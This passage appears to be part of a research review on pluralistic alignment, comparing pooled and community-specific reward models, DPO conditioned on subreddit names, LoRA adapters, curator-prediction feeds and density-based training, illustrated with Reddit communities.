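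In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how people's preferences differ by adding a personal term to a set of shared preferences. For 200 people in one dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part raised accuracy by 3 percentage points over an off-the-shelf reward model, to about 67%, while the personal terms made no measurable difference. When the researchers adapted the model to new people using only 5 comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared part alone. A rival method that gave each person a mix of several reward functions was 99.5% accurate on its training data but only 61% accurate on new comparisons, as happens when a model memorizes noise.

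The model could find personal preferences when they were strong. After the researchers added an artificial preference to a second dataset, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The lack of a benefit in the original data therefore suggests that personal differences there were weak or took a form the model couldn't represent.

This is the best evidence here for pooling, but it concerns individuals rather than communities. A community's preferences are easier to learn than one person's because a subreddit can supply thousands of judgments, its rules push members in the same direction, and people who dislike its norms tend to leave.

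### Alternatives to averaging

A system that must use the same policy everywhere can still weigh the communities differently. The table shows how often each rule gives people the reply they prefer in the earlier choice between the joke and the paragraph.

| Rule | How often it posts the joke | Players | Historians | All judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the higher pooled reward | Always | 90% | 20% | 62% |
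| Match the pooled rate | 62% of the time | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| Protect the worst-off community | 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Use a separate target for each community | Always for players, never for historians | 90% | 80% | 86% |

The separate targets do best because this example gives the system both communities' exact preferences. With only a few judgments from a small community, the system might pick the wrong reply for that community.

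Chakraborty and colleagues' method trains a reward model for each group, then repeatedly improves the assistant for whichever group it currently serves worst. It finds the groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining the models, and repeating, so the groups don't have to be specified in advance. In the joke example, the method raises the historians' satisfaction from 20% to 50% but lowers the players' from 90% to 50%, and overall satisfaction drops by 12 points.

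Less is lost when some responses suit both groups. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 judged responses on behalf of each simulated group. Responses from their method beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. An assistant trained on pooled data with a 10:1 ratio won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority, so protecting the minority did not hurt the majority. There may be no such compromise for a joke that one community loves and another deletes.

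This rule also needs more information than anonymous comparisons provide. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with one comparison per person, a population where everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can distinguish them, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Community labels would reveal a split between subreddits, but not one within a subreddit.

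**Adaptive weights.** A less drastic option is to give every group some influence and raise the weight of groups that are doing badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that maximizing the unweighted average can leave one group with almost no benefit, even when it is possible to meet every group's minimum. Suitable weights can meet those minimums and keep the average as high as the minimums allow. Somebody still has to decide each group's minimum.

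Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, adjust the weights automatically during training. They keep a running average *h<sub>g</sub>* of how well the model serves each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the group's weight in proportion to

$$e^{(1 - h_g)/0.1}.$$

If one community's running average is 0.8 and another's is 0.6, the first gets a weight of 12% and the second gets 88%. When the communities' scores are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average.

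In tests on survey answers from different countries and US demographic groups, adaptive weights improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging. They also had a higher average than a rule that considered only the worst-off group, except with the smallest model on the US data, where that rule averaged 0.823 and adaptive weights averaged 0.780. All three models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and they trained on another model's predictions of what each group would answer, so any errors in those predictions carried over.

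With adaptive weights, the objective is no longer fixed, because the final compromise depends on the course of training and on settings such as the 0.1 in the formula. Adaptive weights can also waste training on communities whose scores cannot improve. If the score measures approval and a community is split evenly over every joke, no reply will satisfy more than half of its members, yet the method would keep raising that community's weight.

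*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble. The method chooses the models and their weights so that the weighted share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. In the joke example, a model that prefers the joke could have a weight of 62% and one that prefers the paragraph 38%. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched people's split preferences better than any single model that always backs one response. This comparison is a weak test in one respect, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also express a 62% preference through the size of its reward gap. The ensemble's advantage is that each of its models can train an assistant with a consistent point of view.

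However, the ensemble can't identify the real communities. A pooled rate of 62% could come from the players and historians, or from two communities that each prefer the joke 62% of the time. Developers also have to decide how to use the models. They could show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Picking at random produces the result in the second row of the table, where the historians still get the joke 62% of the time.

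A model can also keep disagreement visible by predicting a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of their predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, this rule penalizes anything divisive, which is sensible for dangerous instructions but would also lower the ranking of the armour joke in the community that enjoys it.

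Many systems don't have to use the same policy for every community. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single model that takes a user's groups into account, and each comparison helps it learn about every group the user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so r/shittyaskscience could count as both a science community and a humour community. With enough data, the method guarantees that no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of responses to what the model gives its members.

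One test used people's ratings of four coffees to compare a method that accounted for groups with one that ignored them, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion is the average rating a group would give its best fixed choice divided by the average rating it gives what it actually receives. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.28 with the method that ignored groups and 1.08 with the method that accounted for them. Accounting for groups therefore raised that group's satisfaction from about 78% to about 93% of what its best fixed choice would have provided.

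The developer has to define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, which is easy when the groups are subreddits. Small groups remain a problem because the possible error in the guarantee shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. For a community with 1% of the users, the possible error is about ten times as large as for the whole population.

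## How are models built for the norms of one community?

Methods for fitting a model to one community differ mainly in how much data they need from it. A new subreddit may have only a name and a description, while r/AskHistorians has years of votes and deletions. Prompting can work with a description alone. Training usually takes hundreds or thousands of judgments, though a model can apply some of what it learns from one community to others. A few methods need unusual data, such as the identity of the person behind each vote.

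### Describing the community in a prompt

Prompting involves no training. The developer describes the community to an existing language model and asks whether members would approve of a comment. The answer depends on the description and on what the model already learned about the community, which may be a lot for a large subreddit and nothing for a new one.

A model of one community's norms can include its written rules, but *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that two communities can share a rule such as "Be civil" and still differ over which comments break it.

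Language models predict a community's preferences better when they are given more detail about it. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, the model reads a profile of the community and picks the reply that its members liked best, usually from about four. The profiles contained basic facts about the subreddit, a summary by a language model, or raw conversations, and predictions improved with each increase in detail. The best model in the main test still picked the right reply only 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower in subreddits with few subscribers.

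A prompt can also include examples. For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues showed models three labelled comments from the same subreddit, each from a different thread. In another version, the prompt explained Schwartz's theory of basic values and told the model to compare the comment's values with the community's. Each version helped GPT-4o slightly, but neither performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the subreddit's votes.

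Three random examples may be irrelevant to the new comment. If one comment in ten is a joke, the chance that three random examples include no jokes is 0.9³, or 73%. A developer can instead search the community's history for the comments most similar to the new one and put those in the prompt with their scores. For the armour joke, the search might find earlier one-liners that r/AskHistorians members downvoted.

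*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a general method that also needs no training and only a handful of labelled examples. It uses the examples to steer the model's internal activations.

### Adding the community's name as an input

Members often can't explain why they upvote something, which limits what anyone can write in a prompt. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on the votes themselves and put the subreddit's name in front of each question. They call this method community preference optimization (*COMPO*).

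Early comments tend to collect more upvotes because more people see them. Kumar and colleagues used a pair of comments only if the more popular one came later and still had at least twice as many upvotes. This left 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics and gender. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the five topics.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to write the preferred replies, given the subreddit's name and the question. The researchers then freeze a copy as a reference and continue with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a reply's probability since the first stage as its reward:

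$$r(x, y, c) = \lambda \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}$$

Here, *c* is the community, *x* the question, *y* a reply, and *λ* a setting, which was 0.1 in this study. For each pair of a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, training tries to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y^+, c) - r(x, y^-, c))}}.$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that members prefer *y*⁺, and the community is now one of the inputs. Before the second stage, both rewards are 0, so the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that, for the label "r/2007scape", training makes the armour joke 100 times as likely as before and a sourced paragraph one tenth as likely. The joke's reward is then 0.46 and the paragraph's is −0.23. The probability that members prefer the joke rises to 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41. The same model can learn to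 prefer the sourced paragraph for the label "r/AskHistorians".

In a preliminary test, adding the subreddit's name to ordinary reward models raised their accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the topic. The effect on written replies was larger. Asked to predict which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit, GPT-4 chose ComPO's over those of a DPO model without subreddit names 55% to 62% of the time. When Kumar and colleagues gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit on the same topic, its replies won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with those it wrote under the correct name, so the model had learned something specific to each community.

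Human annotators, like GPT-4, preferred ComPO overall. Across eight subreddits, they favoured ComPO in 46.5% of judgments and the DPO model in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. ComPO's lead was largest in r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%). The human results were mixed for the history subreddits, where ComPO had its biggest win in GPT-4's judgments.

The human results should be read with some caution. Agreement between annotators was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect. Most annotators were not regular members of the subreddit they judged, and those new to it browsed it for five to ten minutes first. 18.8% of the DPO model's replies were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% of ComPO's, so part of ComPO's lead may come from writing fewer broken replies.

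One reason for the modest gains is that a question can reveal which subreddit it comes from. For example, a question about paying off a credit card sounds like one from r/personalfinance. Kumar and colleagues found that ComPO was slightly less likely to win when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question alone.

The subreddits within a topic also share all the model's weights, so large ones can still dominate. r/personalfinance supplied 31% of the finance pairs, and r/Bogleheads, a forum for index-fund investors, supplied 1%.

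### Training a separate part for each community

A platform can avoid this competition by training a separate model for every community, but storing thousands of full language models would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. For each table of weights *W* that it changes, the community's version is

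$$W_c = W + \frac{\alpha}{k} B_c A_c,$$

where *B<sub>c</sub>* and *A<sub>c</sub>* are the trained parts, *k* (the rank) controls their size, and *α* scales their effect. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the two trained parts together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The platform can keep one copy of the large model and switch adapters according to where a comment appears.

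Adapters still need a lot of labelled data. *SLM-Mod* (2024) describes a moderation adapter for each subreddit, trained on 8,000 comments. For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues used up to 4,000 comments per subreddit and trained the adapted model to answer with one word, "HIGH" or "LOW".

They also trained small local classifiers, which take less compute to run than a large language model but can't generate text. These classifiers combine a numerical representation of the comment with measurements such as its politeness, readability and sentiment, and learn how much weight to give each. In both cases, training aims to make the correct label as probable as possible.

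Moderators can find it hard to tell what such a model has learned. *Decoding the Rule Book* addresses this with a classifier that scores every word or phrase for each subreddit, based on past deletions. A moderator could compare the scores for a slang term in r/AskHistorians and r/2007scape to see whether it counts against a comment in one but not the other. The classifier performed about as well as ChatGPT.

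Building a separate part of a model for each community also requires deciding where one community ends and another begins. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of grouping 301,429 users from 112 subreddits about city life and well-being, including by subreddit, by who interacted with whom, and by what they wrote about. It then trained adapters on the resulting groups. All five methods showed a trade-off between how easily the community could be identified from an adapter's text and how closely that text resembled real comments. For example, a model of r/2007scape that referred to RuneScape in every sentence would be easy to identify but would not write like real players.

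### Steering a reward model towards one group

Adapters and classifiers can learn a group's preferences from scratch, but much of what they learn will be common to everybody. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to focus training on the differences between groups. For each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, the researchers took a general reward model and trained it further on that country's ratings of chatbot replies.

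The method first discards most of the pairs on which the country's raters and the general model agree. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

$$w = \min\left(1,\ e^{(g(y^+) - g(y^-))/T}\right),$$

where *g* is the general model's score, *y*⁺ is the reply that the rater preferred, and *T* is a setting close to 1. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by *w*. With *T* at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.82 if the general model scores the rater's choice 0.2 points below the alternative. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is only 0.05.

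The new model therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues argue that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme opinion. That may be reasonable for a country, but it could be a mistake for a subreddit with unusual rules. If a general model rates the armour joke highly and r/AskHistorians members reject it, the disagreement is strong because the local norm is unusual, and the method would give that disagreement little weight.

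The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries, with two general models as starting points. The middle column covers only the pairs on which a country's raters disagreed with the general model.

| Further training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs in dispute | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
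| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone taught the model to contradict the general model so often that it did worse than guessing. Filtering and weighting together beat ordinary training by 1.3 points with OpenAssistant, but with Tülu 3, the newer and larger model, they did slightly worse than no further training.

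The middle column matters most for a community target. When the general model's preference differed from the raters', even the tuned model matched the raters only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't treat a low figure as a failure, because they want each model to keep most of the general model's preferences. A moderator who wanted local norms would probably disagree, since a local model is supposed to be useful for the disputed pairs.

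In a second test, the average similarity between the models' scores and survey answers rose from 83% to 90%. But this test covered only four countries, and the researchers had left out two others because ordinary training worked better there. A country is also a looser group than a subreddit, because most people don't choose their country for its norms. All the ratings were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico.

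### Predicting what chosen judges would approve

All of these methods take for granted whose judgments count. He, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Cura*, let a community decide by appointing curators. The system shows everyone the posts that it expects the curators to approve, and works as follows:

1. An administrator chooses the curators and a threshold, such as approval by half of them.
2. When somebody submits a post, a model predicts each curator's vote from the post's text, its author, the community, the date and a few other details.
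3. If the share of curators who have upvoted the post, or probably would, is below the threshold, the post stays in a less visible "backstage" area.
4. Each time a member votes, the model takes one more training step on that vote and predicts the curators' votes again. The post can then move to the main feed, or back out of it.

The model learns a separate representation of every user, so it can tell whose votes predict the curators' votes. This could help r/AskHistorians with readers who vote without knowing the rules. If the people who upvote the armour joke usually like what the curators dislike, their upvotes would count for little or even lower its chances. (Cura handles posts, but the same approach should work for comments.)

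He and colleagues trained the model on nearly 2 million votes by Reddit users who had made their voting history public. Three quarters were upvotes, and the most active 10% of users had cast 86% of them all. To prevent the model from simply learning to predict upvotes by active users, the training loss gives the vote *v* of user *u* on post *p* a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of times } u \text{ voted } v} \times \frac{\text{all votes on } p}{\text{votes } v \text{ on } p} \times m,$$

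where *m* is 1 for an upvote and 1.5 for a downvote. Suppose somebody has cast 100 upvotes and 10 downvotes, and a post has 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes. This person's upvote on the post would have a weight of 0.0125 and their downvote a weight of 0.75, which is 60 times as much.

On a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, the model predicted 82% of votes correctly. A similar model that predicted the majority's vote on each post got 66%. This suggests that a community's curators can have their own standard that a simple vote count would not reflect.

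The 82% accuracy is for posts on which the model may have already seen other people's votes. On new posts, accuracy started at 73% and rose to 82% after ten votes and 92% after twenty. The 92% probably describes a small and unusual set of popular posts, because the average post in the data had fewer than four votes.

Changing the curators also changes the feed in ways people can recognize. Twenty participants saw pairs of feeds from the same subreddit and picked the one they thought a particular group had curated. They were right 84.7% of the time, though some pairs were easy. Everyone could tell the version of r/worldnews curated by members of r/india from the one curated by members of r/france, perhaps because the stories were about different countries. The test shows that the choice of curators affects what appears in a feed, but it doesn't show whether the curators would be happy with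 the result.

Cura's main practical weakness is that it requires a record of who cast each vote. Reddit has this information, but outsiders usually see only a comment's net score. Cura also gives a great deal of power to whoever appoints the curators.

### Learning from replies without votes or labels

Some communities have no usable vote record, and asking members to rate replies can be expensive or even harmful, as in a support group for people with eating disorders. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) instead use the replies a community has already accepted. They assume that members are more likely to approve of a reply if it resembles those accepted in similar situations.

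The method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and collects the replies to them. It then measures how close a candidate reply *x* is to each collected reply *x<sub>j</sub>* and takes the average:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-(x - x_j)^2 / (2h^2)}$$

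Here, *h* is the kernel width, which controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with one. Suppose the accepted replies are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and *h* is 0.5.

| Candidate's position | Closeness to 1.0 | Closeness to 1.1 | Closeness to 1.2 | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
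| 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The method labels the candidate at 1.1 as preferred and the one at 2.0 as rejected. It then trains a language model on many such pairs with DPO, as if members had made the choices.

Gerard and Volkova tested whether density matches real preferences using pairs of replies from seven subreddits, where votes showed which reply in each pair members preferred.

| Method | Range across subreddits | Average | r/AskHistorians |
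|---|---|---|---|
| Density among replies in similar contexts | 57–72% | 64% | 72% |
| Density among 1,000 random replies | 49–68% | 57% | 60% |
| Reward model trained on labelled preferences | 65–80% | 72% | 74% |

The r/AskHistorians result is impressive for a method that uses no labels, but the test had only 164 pairs, so the difference between 72% and 74% is about three pairs.

The method in the second row, which Gerard and Volkova call "global", uses replies from a single community rather than pooling across communities, and it ignores the question each reply answered. Its lower accuracy shows that context matters within a subreddit, since a good answer to a question about bread may be a bad answer to one about icing. This result does not show whether a community needs its own target. Testing that would require scoring r/AskHistorians replies against another subreddit's replies, much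 as Kumar and colleagues gave ComPO the wrong community's name.

In this test, the replies used to measure density included ones that members had preferred and ones they had not. Density therefore measured how typical a reply was, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to an injunctive one. In a subreddit full of tired jokes, another tired joke will have a high density.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating-disorder communities on three platforms and for discussions of war on VK, a Russian social network. Language models judged which of two replies fitted the community better. The table shows how often they chose the density-trained model's reply.

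| Community | Against the original model | Against examples in the prompt | Against training on community text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| War, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

(The paper's text gives 58.8% for the last comparison on Reddit, but its table has 53.8%.)

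Most of the improvement over the original model seems to come from any training on the community's text, because density training beats ordinary training by a much smaller margin. The judges agreed with the majority of human experts in 78% of 200 test cases, so they are useful but imperfect. All versions used Pythia-2.8B, a small model, so the results don't show that density training would beat a much stronger model with good examples in its prompt.

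The method also ranks the candidates even when all of them are bad. In the one-dimensional example, candidates at 3.0 and 3.5 have densities of about 0.0009 and 0.00001. Both are far from anything the community has accepted, but the method still labels the first "preferred". Gerard and Volkova give a real case from a discussion of whether a weight-loss drug from certain pharmacies was safe. The method preferred a definition of the keto diet to a confused reply that was at least about the drug.

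It also copies whatever a community accepts, including misinformation. Gerard and Volkova advise against using it across a whole platform, or in communities that are small, polarized or changing quickly.

### What can a new community do?

Designers of recommender systems call the lack of data about a new user or item the cold-start problem. Each method handles it differently.

| Method | Local data in the studies | What happens with almost none |
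|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description, sometimes with a few examples or conversations | It works immediately, but the model may know little about the community |
| Community's name as an input | From 153 pairs (r/askastronomy) to 72,335 (r/personalfinance) | An unfamiliar name adds little, so the model falls back on what similar questions have in common |
| Adapter or local classifier | About 4,000 to 8,000 labelled comments | There is nothing to train on, so the community has to borrow |
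| Steered reward model | Ratings from more than 20 people per country | The general reward model stays almost unchanged |
| Cura | Usually thousands of votes with known voters | The model can't learn the curators' tastes |
| Density | Thousands to millions of posts or replies | Similar contexts are hard to find, and the scores are noisy |

The minimums are uncertain. He and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 votes per community and five per curator, partly because Cura did no better than guessing in r/ScienceFacts, which had 137 votes. But fewer than 30 of those votes were available for testing. The next smallest subreddit had 2,076 votes and an accuracy of 79%, so the real minimum per community could be anywhere between 137 and 2,076.

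Density needs more data than its reported results suggest. Gerard and Volkova report that it reached 95% of its best accuracy with 50 training pairs in r/askhr and 250 in r/AskCulinary, though it needed 1,450 in r/AskHistorians. But its best accuracy in r/AskCulinary was only 57%, so 95% of that is 54%, barely better than chance. With 50 pairs, there are also fewer than 150 contexts to choose from, so the method presumably uses them all and loses the advantage of selecting similar ones.

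Models trained on older communities can also be used to moderate a new one. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines adapters trained on deleted comments from seven subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and r/Games, to moderate 30 subreddits that supplied no training data. For each comment, the system gives the most weight to adapters from subreddits with similar comments, then either adds up the weights of the adapters that would delete it or takes a majority vote.

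The best version scored an F1 of 0.72, versus 0.66 for one model trained on all seven subreddits together. As with Chandrasekharan and colleagues' classifiers, flagging every comment might score about 0.67, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Scores also depended on whether a new subreddit resembled the old ones. In one set of tests, they ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, a gaming community.

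Goyal and colleagues also trained adapters for five kinds of rule violation, such as incivility and spam, rather than for particular subreddits. Their best score was lower, at 0.67, but they were more consistent, with a range of 0.58 to 0.69 in the same set of tests. Their consistency makes them a safer choice for a community unlike any of the seven, and it fits the evidence that many subreddits share some norms.

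The system is limited in how well it can serve new communities, because it chooses adapters based on the comment and ignores which subreddit the comment appears in. The armour joke mentions a game skill, so it probably resembles comments in r/Games more than those in r/AskHistorians. If there were three adapters, with similarities of 0.5 for r/Games, 0.4 for r/AskReddit and 0.3 for r/AskHistorians, the system's formula would give them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Under the weighted rule, the r/Games adapter would decide alone, and the joke would probably stay up even in a new forum for historians.

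A new forum could instead choose adapters using its own first few decisions. Suppose the r/AskHistorians adapter agreed with 20 of the moderators' first 25 decisions and the r/Games adapter with only 12. The forum would then have good reason to start with the r/AskHistorians adapter, long before it had the thousands of comments needed to train its own. Goyal and colleagues mention learning the weights from data, but did not try it because they wanted moderators to see how the system chose its adapters.

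## Do models trained for one community predict its judgments better?

A model trained on one community's votes usually predicts that community's votes slightly better than a model trained on many communities' votes. The most direct evidence comes from VASTU, for which Goyal and colleagues took up to 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits about gaming, science, advice, politics, and questions and answers. Half of each subreddit's comments had net scores in its top 5% and half in its bottom 70%, and the models had to tell the two groups apart.

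For each of four kinds of model, the researchers trained a pooled version on about 60,000 comments from all 15 subreddits and a local version on about 4,000 comments from a single subreddit.

| Model | Pooled AUROC | Local AUROC, average of 15 subreddits | Spread between subreddits (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
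| BERT (an older language model) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| ModernBERT (a newer version) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.74 means a model ranks a highly upvoted comment above one from the bottom 70% in 74% of pairs. Sorting a real thread would be harder because the test leaves out comments between the 70th and 95th percentiles. The score also depends on the cutoff for "highly upvoted", with local ModernBERT scoring 0.70 for the top 10% and 0.79 for the top 1%.

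Two ready-made aggregate scores did much worse. DialogRPT, a model trained on votes from across Reddit, reached 0.59. Ranking comments from least to most toxic gave 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so low toxicity is clearly a poor substitute for approval. Highly upvoted comments tended to be a little more toxic than the others, but the data leave out comments that moderators deleted, so this doesn't show that members like abuse.

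### Why is the local advantage so small?

Logistic regression gained 0.04 from local training, but ModernBERT gained only 0.01. Because of rounding, ModernBERT's true gain could be anything from almost zero to 0.02. Its predicted probabilities were no better, with an average squared error of 0.21 for both versions, compared with 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50%.

The gain is also well within the spread between subreddits, but that doesn't settle whether it is real. If local ModernBERT had outperformed by 0.01 in all 15 subreddits, the advantage would be convincing even though some subreddits are harder to predict than others. Goyal and colleagues report averages but not the 15 differences.

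They also appear to have tested each pooled model on comments from all the subreddits together, which may understate its performance. Such a test compares a highly upvoted comment in r/AskHistorians with an ordinary one in r/2007scape, which no moderator needs to do. A pooled model could rank the comments within each subreddit perfectly and still lose points for scoring all the gaming comments a little too high.

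Even if the gap is real, its size could have two explanations. Communities may reward mostly the same things, leaving local training little to add. Or they may differ a lot, but the pooled model makes up for it by learning from 15 times as many comments. In the second case, local models should pull ahead as communities collect more votes.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training a pooled model on only 4,000 comments, about 267 from each subreddit. The first two rows below show ModernBERT's actual results, and the third shows invented results for this test.

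| Training data | If communities mostly agree | If extra data makes up for real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 comments from one subreddit | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 60,000 comments from all 15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 comments from all 15 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

It would also help to score r/AskHistorians comments with the r/2007scape model, and to train a model on all 60,000 comments, each labeled with its subreddit. The labels would let the model learn from all the communities without having to treat them alike.

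In VASTU, adding the subreddit's name and description when fine-tuning two small language models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, raised AUROC by only 0.01. If the models were trained on data pooled across subreddits, the small gain suggests that the communities' judgments have a large common core. But the name would have given a model no new information if it was trained on a single subreddit. The paper describes the training data as community-specific but also leaves community-specific adapters for future work, so it isn't clear how the models were trained.

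*The Language of Approval* made a larger comparison and found a wider gap. It used XGBoost to predict which posts would do well in 100 subreddits, and got an AUROC of 0.654 for the pooled model and an average of 0.726 for the local ones. It also compared the two kinds of model on each subreddit's own posts. Local training raised AUROC by 0.10 to 0.23 in the ten subreddits where it helped most, including r/pcmasterrace, r/DnD and r/nosleep, and lowered it by 0.10 to 0.17 in the ten where it hurt most, including r/selfie and r/PrequelMemes.

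The local models' losses to the pooled model are good evidence that the amount of data matters. With unlimited data, a local model should never do worse than a pooled one on its own community, because it could learn the pooled model's rule if no better rule existed. The researchers suspect that it is hard to tell from text why people upvote selfies and memes. Neither model saw the images, but finding a weak signal in the text takes more examples, which favours the pooled model because it has more of them.

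Local training helped more in communities with distinctive language. On average, the language of the ten subreddits that gained most from it was about 50% further from the Reddit average than that of the ten that lost most. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the test left out the 80 subreddits in between, and most platforms' decisions would concern communities like those.

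### Features that help in one community and hurt in another

If the same features predicted approval everywhere, local models would have no advantage except through chance fits to their data. To see whether the predictive features differ between communities, Goyal and colleagues used the SHAP method to divide each XGBoost prediction into contributions from the model's inputs. For each topic, they averaged these contributions over comments and subreddits. A positive average means the feature pushed predictions towards approval.

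| Feature | Towards approval | Away from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive, agreeable and polite language | Advice (+0.121) | Gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048), politics (−0.029) |
| "I" and "me" | Advice (+0.098) | Science (−0.070), questions and answers (−0.066) |
| Asking questions | Questions and answers (+0.049), science (+0.036) | Advice (−0.067), politics (−0.035) |
| Words about reasoning or certainty | Advice (+0.013) | Politics (−0.037), science (−0.023) |

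Most of these patterns make sense. Someone giving advice about debt may do well by describing their own experience, while a reader of r/science wants evidence beyond one person's account. Readable writing helped in most topics, so some preferences seem to be widely shared.

However, the sign of a feature's average contribution doesn't reliably show whether more of that feature helps. SHAP measures contributions relative to the model's average prediction, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel out across all comments, and a feature can matter a lot and still average close to zero. Plotting each comment's contribution against its politeness, for example, would show the direction more clearly.

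The averages are also small. If they are in log-odds, the usual unit for XGBoost, +0.121 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 53%. Cancellation may partly explain the small averages, but small reversals would also help explain why pooling worsens predictions so little.

Topic averages can also hide differences between subreddits. For example, the three advice subreddits include r/legaladvice, which bans the personal anecdotes that "I" often introduces. But feature rankings were fairly similar across subreddits on the same topic, with an average correlation of 0.71. One model per topic might therefore perform about as well as one per subreddit while learning from three times as much data, though VASTU doesn't test this. Similarly, within communities, Gerard and Volkova's estimates of approval got worse when they compared a reply with too wide or too narrow a range of contexts.

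### Why do prompted models reject comments that members like?

Goyal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini without training them on votes. GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.62 when given the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. Local ModernBERT reached 0.74 without either.

Part of that gap may come from the form of the answers. The prompted models answered only "HIGH" or "LOW", while ModernBERT gave a probability, so it could rank one comment above another even when it would accept both. If scores are normally distributed, a model with an AUROC of 0.74 would get about 0.68 when limited to yes-or-no answers. On that basis, training would beat prompting by about 0.06 rather than 0.12.

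With the plainest prompts, the models mostly answered "LOW". Goyal and colleagues report that the models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities valued, but this can't be true of all three. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.41 with the plain prompt, so it must have accepted at least 26% of the valued comments, even if every comment it accepted was valued. It therefore rejected at most 74% of them. Only GPT-5-mini, with an F1 of 0.20, could have rejected more than 80%.

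The researchers suspect that safety training taught the models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitized". The prompt's wording could matter just as much, because it asked whether a comment would reach the top 5%, while half of the test comments had done so. If a quality is three times as common in the top 5% as elsewhere, a comment with that quality would have a 75% chance of being highly upvoted in the test but about a 14% chance in the real subreddit, so "LOW" would be the right answer to the question as asked.

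Asking the models to reason step by step, or to consider Schwartz's basic human values, cut false rejections by nearly 30 percentage points but barely improved AUROC. This suggests that the models labeled more comments "HIGH" without getting much better at telling the comments apart.

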